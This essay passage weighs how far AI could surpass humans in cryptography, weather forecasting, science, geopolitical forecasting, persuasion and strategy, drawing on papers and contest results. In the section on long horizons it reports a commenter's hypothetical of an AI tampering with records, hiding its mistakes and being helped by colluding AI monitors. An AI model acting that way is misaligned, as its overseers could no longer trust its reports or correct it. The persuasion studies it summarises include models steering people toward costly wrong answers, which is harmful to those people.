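AI also failed to solve more than 90% of the problems OpenAI gave it for the October release, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Its success rate was low, but still very good for problems that no human had yet solved.

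In cryptography, AI has found a weakness that expert reviewers missed. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. But two years is a short time in cryptography, and this is better evidence that reviewers overlook things than that older, more heavily studied schemes are about to be broken.

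### Weather and chaos

Grace expected little headroom in weather forecasting because the atmosphere is chaotic. Suppose a forecast starts with an error ε, the error doubles every τ days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts

τ × log₂(E/ε)

days. If errors double every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate buy only five more days. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, got much the same figure from detailed simulations.

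The formula alone would allow forecasts of any length, given good enough data. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that forecasts are more limited than this, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms. Each improvement in the data would then extend forecasts by less than the one before, and there would be a limit to their length however good the data became. Meteorologists have traditionally put that limit at about two weeks.

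Machine learning has improved real forecasts within this limit. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) compared DeepMind's GenCast with the leading conventional system, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs on a supercomputer. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, and it produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. The European centre has issued daily forecasts from its own machine-learning model since February 2025, and reports gains of up to 20% on some measures. Machine learning has made forecasting much faster, but the improvement in accuracy, though useful, is modest. Nobody has yet issued reliable day-by-day forecasts for a month ahead.

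Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, ran GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, twice for every day of 2020. Before each run, they adjusted the model's starting state until the run matched the weather that had followed. This reduced errors at ten days by 86% on average, and the runs kept some skill for more than 30 days. Because the adjustments used the later weather, the results don't show that anyone could make such accurate forecasts in advance.

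The adjustments used weather from after the starting date, so these were not forecasts. The experiment tested whether some plausible starting state would have led the model to the right weather weeks later, and apparently one would. That counts against a hard limit at two weeks. But when Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into a different model, errors fell by at most 21% and the benefit peaked at four days, so most of the adjustment had probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) had also found that a similar model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model without that growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

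So Grace's example still holds, though the limit is less certain. A superintelligence could extract more from existing satellite data, because some of the errors in today's starting states are systematic and better analysis could find them. But it could not deduce the position of every gust, because nobody has collected the data that would require.

AI Impacts, Grace's organisation, turned the point into a general argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). It imagines a mind that has unlimited computing power but is still bound by physics. Such a mind would have to predict from measurements, and quantum mechanics guarantees some imprecision in even the best of them. In a chaotic system, that tiny uncertainty grows until the prediction is useless. This sets a low limit on how well even the cleverest mind can predict such systems, and AI Impacts suspects that the human brain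 is one of them.

I think this is right about exact prediction, and it answers anyone who pictures a superintelligence calculating the future in detail. But it leaves a lot open, because averages are often enough to plan with. We can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, but we know that spring will be warmer than winter. Control is also easier than prediction. A pilot who can't forecast the turbulence an hour ahead can still land the plane by correcting for each gust as it comes.

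### Research that is slow to test or hard to judge

Most science can't be checked by computer the way a Lean proof can. A biologist with a good idea still has to grow cells to test it. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had made ideas easier to produce and left experiments as slow as before. Slow experiments are also the bottleneck in Grace's scenario of a brief golden age in which medicine lags behind.

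A backlog leaves little room for faster results until laboratories speed up, but there may still be room for better thinking, because a better thinker might choose better experiments. Applying Amdahl's law to Grace's dispute with her critics means assuming that the experimental part of a project is fixed, which it need not be. If nine in ten drug candidates fail in trials, a system that could pick out the successes beforehand might get up to ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials, even if each trial took just as long.

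Whether anything could pick them out depends on whether existing data contain the answer. The data did for protein structures. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had collected over half a century, and it could then replace many experiments that nobody had yet done. For the effects of a new drug on the human body, the data may not exist. The problem is then more like forecasting the weather, and somebody has to run the trial.

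Other research needs no laboratory but is hard to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work, mostly analysis of the AI industry, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

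In the same month that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, it could not do an analyst's job well enough to satisfy the analyst's employer. This is not evidence of a low limit on performance, since the employees did better than the models and nobody supposes they are the best analysts possible. Progress in analysis may have been slower because success is harder to check. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, so a program searching for one can try a million times. Epoch's models had no such check, and when they compared their own output with better work by people, they rated their own higher.

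## Are games and checkable problems a fair guide to strategy, forecasting and persuasion?

AI's success with proofs and its weakness at an analyst's job are roughly what critics of the argument from games would have predicted. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a clear score and a full view of the position. Above all, a program can practise them almost without limit, at almost no cost. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, under changing rules, and nobody can replay one to see how a different campaign would have done. Mathematics is more like Go than like politics, because a failed attempt at a proof uses up only computing time. On the critics' view, machines have gone far past people where practice is easy to repeat and success is obvious, and that tells us little about business, diplomacy or war.

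Hidden information is probably the least important of these differences, because machines have also surpassed people at poker and Stratego. But both games still have fixed rules, a score and unlimited practice, so these results don't answer most of the objection.

### Does skill matter less over long horizons?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the advantage of superior intelligence shrinks as plans extend further into the future. They accept that AI may become far better than people at processing information. In their account, a sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule of thumb over a medium horizon but does no better over a long one, because small uncertainties grow too large. They therefore expect AI to excel at work that people can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or bridge design,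 and to have much less of an advantage in setting a company's strategy for the next decade.

They also argue that a program that learns by trial and error has to succeed now and then, or it has nothing to learn from. If each step of a plan carries a 5% risk of a dead end, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a hundred-step plan about 0.6% of the time. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but a company can't go back a year and try another plan.

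Like Grace, they compare AI with aided humans. Their test case is a competition between two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. If AI adds little as chief executive, the second firm should be able to compete with the first.

Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors had scored about 1.2 above it, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence. In the same data, executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. And the differences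 among Swedish men are very small compared with the difference between a person and a machine that reads a million times as much.

One commenter on the essay also thought this was its weakest part, since boards choose executives imperfectly and experience matters too. The commenter agreed that short, well-defined tasks suit AI best, but denied that this makes people safe. An AI with only human-level skill at long-range planning could still use superhuman short-range skills to tamper with records and hide its mistakes. People would need other AI systems to catch it, and if those systems also had bad goals, they might help it instead. This is a good reply because it moves the argument from strategy, where room above human ability is uncertain, to tasks such as finding flaws in software and cryptography, where AI has already found things that experts missed.

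Another reader pointed out that science needs long-range plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture years before Grigori Perelman made it work. Barak and Edelman had classed science as short-term work because people can judge a finished paper on its merits. Being able to check the work along the way seems to be what matters, not how long the work takes.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

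The journalist Timothy B. Lee drew a different contrast with chess in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023). He argued that more computing power always makes a chess program stronger because the rules contain everything the program needs to know, whereas most important work depends on knowledge that someone has to go out and get. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in his search for a good light bulb filament. A graduate student who reaches the frontier of physics after 20 textbooks would not become superhuman by reading 200. Lee suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it had learned what people know.

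In mathematics, models that had learned largely from human writing went on to prove things no human knew. But a mathematician can discover a theorem without collecting new facts about the world, so Lee's argument may still hold for engineering or war, where somebody has to test new designs and weapons.

Lee put the problem to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had imagined an AI taking over with nanotechnology. Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer could choose structures that tolerate uncertainty, as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Strategy could be similar, because a plan that works in most possible futures need not depend on predicting which one will happen. Such robust designs and plans reduce the need for trial and error, though Bostrom gave no reason to think they exist for every purpose.

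Lee also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners would fail because the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. Lee expects that rocket companies will have the best AI for rockets, and that armies will keep their knowledge from a rogue machine. But AI may be better placed than a planner to gather scattered knowledge. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, noted that ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day, and asked how efficiently it would have to learn to extract something useful from them.

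### How much better could forecasts be?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most testable version of the objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think there are relatively few real tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. At other tasks, they argue, people are already close to the limit, and much of the remaining error is irreducible. They predict that AI will not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

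For forecasting, the limit has an exact form. Let the chance of an event, given the available information, be p, and let someone forecast it at f. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term. If p is 0.7 and the forecast is 0.6, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Even a perfect reasoner's expected score would be 0.21, only 0.01 better. Someone who always answered 50% would get 0.25.

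But better information lowers the floor. Suppose a new poll splits such events into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance and the other with a 50% chance. Their floors are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The poll has lowered the best possible score by 0.04, four times the improvement that perfect judgement could have made without the poll. An AI could therefore beat people either by weighing the same facts better or by finding facts they missed. Nobody can observe p for a single election, so nobody can tell directly how close the best forecasters are to the floor.

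Actual scores do put a rough limit on how far AI could surpass people at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting systems, in October 2025. A perfect score is zero, so no forecaster could have beaten them by more than about 0.08. They had beaten coin-flipping by about 0.17. The actual room for improvement depends on how much of the remaining 0.08 is irreducible.

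AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. In 1980 an observer might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified superforecasters, teams of them did better than individuals, and improved ways of combining forecasts raised accuracy again. Evolution also did not select people for good Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts. The group admits, though, that the remaining room in forecasting "may not be very much" and that forecasting was a good example for Narayanan and Kapoor to choose. Earlier experts were not at the limit, which is a good reason to doubt that today's are exactly there, but today's could still be close.

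Kaj Sotala points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that prediction can have limits without people being near them. In Tetlock's tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than other participants were 100 days ahead. They reportedly also beat intelligence analysts with access to secret data, though the source for this is an anonymous remark to a newspaper columnist. Sotala thinks machines could go further because human experts can usually simulate only about three interacting causes in their heads, while a computer can follow thousands.

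He also reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts do well or badly. Chess masters, mathematicians and weather forecasters do well, while stockbrokers, intelligence analysts and parole officers do badly. Shanteau's explanation was that the first group gets quick, clear feedback on repeated tasks. So people are weakest in the fields that critics of the argument from games care about. If people are weak there because they lack feedback, a better learner may have a lot of room above them, but it may have almost none if stock prices and parolees are simply unpredictable.

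### What have forecasting contests found?

Each season the website Metaculus runs a forecasting cup with about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and wars. In the summer of 2025 a bot Metaculus had built on an ordinary language model came 37th out of 551. In the spring 2026 cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places and a specialised AI system came third. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places. This was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

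Luck has a large effect on who wins a contest of fifty questions, and a leaderboard compares individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking of teams. A fairer test of their prediction is the regular match between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, and that four of them finished ahead of every individual bot. The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a 20-point deficit means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

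Results from ForecastBench are similar. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate their current performance, and it planned a new round for the autumn. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster de Neufville writes that a year earlier he had doubted that language models could compete with the best people, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. Their success with open mathematical problems changed his mind. He also works with an AI forecasting company, however.

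When a machine matches human ability, that does not yet show how much room there is above it. A machine that will go far past people and one that will stop at their level look the same when they reach it. Small leads are also hard to detect. Suppose the forecaster above, who answers 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7, competes with a perfect rival who answers 0.7 every time. The difference between their scores varies so much with the outcomes that it takes about 340 independent questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error. In the spring match, the professionals answered only 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

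Another result supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters see the market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A market price combines information from many people, often including some who use AI. If neither superforecasters nor machines can clearly improve on it, there may be little room for improvement on such questions, though again a small lead would be hard to detect.

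These contests also leave out the forecasts that strategy needs most, which are conditional ones, such as what will happen if a government raises taxes or sends the fleet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that about a year earlier AI had done significantly worse on such questions, and that experts still thought it was worse at them than the top superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September.

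### Can a small advantage add up?

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the size of the margin, they could be wrong about its importance. If one side has a 52% chance of winning each of a series of equal and independent contests, its chance of winning most of them is about 62% over 100 contests, 89% over 1,000, and almost 100% over 10,000. The effect is larger if winnings are bet again. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet, who stakes 4% of her wealth each time, will typically double her money in about 900 bets and multiply it nearly 3,000 times in 10,000.

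Trading, advertising and hacking offer thousands of such contests, but war and high politics offer few, because governments rarely make decisions that large and each one changes the next. Luck would mostly outweigh a 2% advantage there. Success also attracts opposition. A trader who keeps winning moves prices against herself, and a country that keeps winning may drive its neighbours to form an alliance.

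The lead over the best available rival is the advantage that compounds, so opponents with equally good AI would cancel it, as Grace's virtual lawyers do. For the same reason, Barak and Edelman's human executive is safe if her AI advisers are loyal to her and as good as her rival's. A temporary lead might still be enough where early gains are hard to reverse.

### How persuasive is AI?

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, and give the example of trying to talk a dog out of a bone. AI Futures Project answers that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have imagined Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Neither comparison is strong evidence, but several experiments have directly tested how well AI persuades people.

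Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human debater. Without those facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human. The human debaters were ordinary participants, so the study shows that AI can be more persuasive than amateurs in a short debate.

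Schoenegger and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People earned money for correct answers on a quiz while either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong ones. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. Claude succeeded about 7.6 percentage points more often than the humans, and it was also better at steering people towards wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. That counts against the prediction as worded. But the quiz-takers were mistaken about the facts and thought they were serving their own interests, which is different from being persuaded to hand over their savings or betray their country. The human persuaders were also not professionals.

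The largest experiment suggests that better models bring modest gains in persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models trained with ten times as much computing moved opinion by about 1.6 more points on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade helped more, as did telling it to pack its arguments with facts, although the most persuasive versions also made more false claims. Between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. The experiment did not test the models against human persuaders in conversation, so it measures how persuasion improves with better AI, not how AI compares with people.

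If each tenfold increase in model size keeps adding 1.6 points, a model a thousand times larger would gain about 5 points. That is small compared with what chess programs gained from computing power, but it could decide a close election if only one side had the system and could get voters to talk to it. Unlike participants in an experiment, who have agreed to listen, voters can close the window, and they also hear from the other side.

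### Strategy itself

Nobody has tested long-run strategy directly by having AI systems and well-aided people run comparable companies, campaigns or countries for years and comparing the results. Such a test faces the obstacle Barak and Edelman described, because each trial would take years and nobody could repeat it with one decision changed. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a partial substitute. Alexander reports that its researchers use Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to study forecasts of cause and effect. Because Freeciv is a game, they can load a saved position, change a single decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes, which they couldn't do with a real company or country. This could show whether AI understands the consequences of a choice in a complicated world.
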